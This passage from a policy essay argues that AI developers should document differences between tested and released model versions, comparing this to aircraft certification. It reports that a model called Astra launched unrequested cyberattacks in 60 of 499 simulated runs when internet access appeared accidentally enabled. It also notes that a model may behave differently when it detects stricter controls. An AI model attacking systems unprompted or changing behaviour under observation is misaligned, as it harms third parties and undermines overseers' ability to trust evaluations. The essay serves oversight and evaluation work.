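| Effect on the result | With classifiers on and a person watching, fewer attacks would probably succeed | The size of either effect; the effect of any later training, in either direction |
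| Test equipment | A simulation in which internet access seemed to be on by accident; about 500 runs for each of two sets of instructions in OpenAI's account | A fixed version of the scaffold and simulation; which runs lie behind the rate of 29.2 percent and which behind the rate of 12 percent |
| Later changes | Revisions to the system card on 9, 22 and 29 September; new always-on agents that run on Astra | Whether OpenAI has changed the weights, prompts or classifiers since release |

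The monitoring may be the most important entry. OpenAI added it to all external uses of Astra that involve tools, as a further protection against harmful actions that nobody asked for. Cyber classifiers are mainly meant to stop people from misusing the model, but in AISI's simulation Astra attacked without being asked to. Whether the monitor would have stopped those attacks could matter more than the missing classifiers, which readers have focused on because AISI disclosed that they were off.

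A statement needs a field for later changes because a change can make an old result more relevant as well as less. OpenAI added its new always-on agents, which it calls dots, to the system card on 29 September, one day after AISI published its results. An always-on agent may work for long periods without anyone to answer its questions, and in that respect it is closer to AISI's simulation than an ordinary chat is.

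The test set-up may have changed too. On 1 October, AISI announced that it had recently made security changes to its evaluation environment. OpenAI had also planned to recommend security controls to outside testers for their riskier runs. Anyone who repeats the Astra test should record which set-up they use, because a model may behave differently if it detects stricter controls.

OpenAI could fill the gaps in the first two rows in an afternoon, and AISI could probably do the same for the equipment. Somebody would have to rerun the simulation with the released weights to fill in the effect on the result. Astra attacked in 60 of the 499 runs that did not explicitly ban using the internet. By the formula for equivalence tests, with the same risks of error as before, about 75 runs of the released version would be enough to rule out a rise of 10 percentage points in the attack rate, and about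 550 would be enough to rule out a rise of 5. Both numbers are reasonable, since AISI has already done a thousand runs.

### Cost, secrecy and moving targets

Most of the record takes very little work if the developer makes it at the time of the test, though developers could object that the requirements cause delay when a launch is close, as aircraft makers do about conformity inspections. A developer can hash the checkpoint when the test begins and compare it with the release later, and neither step delays a launch unless the comparison shows a worrying difference. Judging the effect of the differences takes much more work. A developer can restrict that work to results that support an important claim, and the EU's Code already lets it keep earlier assessments that are still appropriate.

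Developers may already have some of the equipment needed to identify the tested version. To prevent theft, the Code requires signatories to keep a secure registry of every device that stores unreleased weights, and to use attested hardware where appropriate. OpenAI already encrypts its Astra checkpoints and controls access to them. A company that tracks every copy should be able to identify the one it lent to AISI.

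Confidentiality is a more serious difficulty. Competitors could learn how a developer trains its models from a list of changes between two checkpoints, and a precise account of the classifiers could help people evade them. Aircraft makers have trade secrets too, and the FAA handles this by inspecting their drawings without publishing them. An AI developer could likewise give the full statement to the evaluator and the regulator, and publish the hashes with a short summary. The public would then have to trust the people who read the full version, as passengers do. But the developer can't reasonably keep secret the fact that the released version differs from the tested one, since a statement like "The evaluators tested an earlier checkpoint, and we trained it further on refusals" gives away very little.

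The most fundamental objection is that AI has no fixed type design. Astra, for example, has stricter settings for teenagers, and OpenAI has trained it to refuse more requests from users flagged as high-risk. Two people who ask the same question on the same day may be using different configurations, so it is fair to ask which one the tested version should match.

Aircraft designs also change, so EASA uses the design at the time of the test as its reference. An AI developer can do the same with a dated reference configuration. OpenAI's system card already has a dated change log, with three sets of revisions in its first four weeks, so keeping one is evidently possible.

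When settings vary between users, the developer can describe the rule that determines them and test the extremes. For Astra, that might mean testing the configurations for an ordinary adult and for a flagged user, much as an aircraft maker tests at the heaviest and lightest permitted weights. This works if behaviour under intermediate settings falls between the two results, an assumption that is usually safe for aircraft weight but less safe for a language model.
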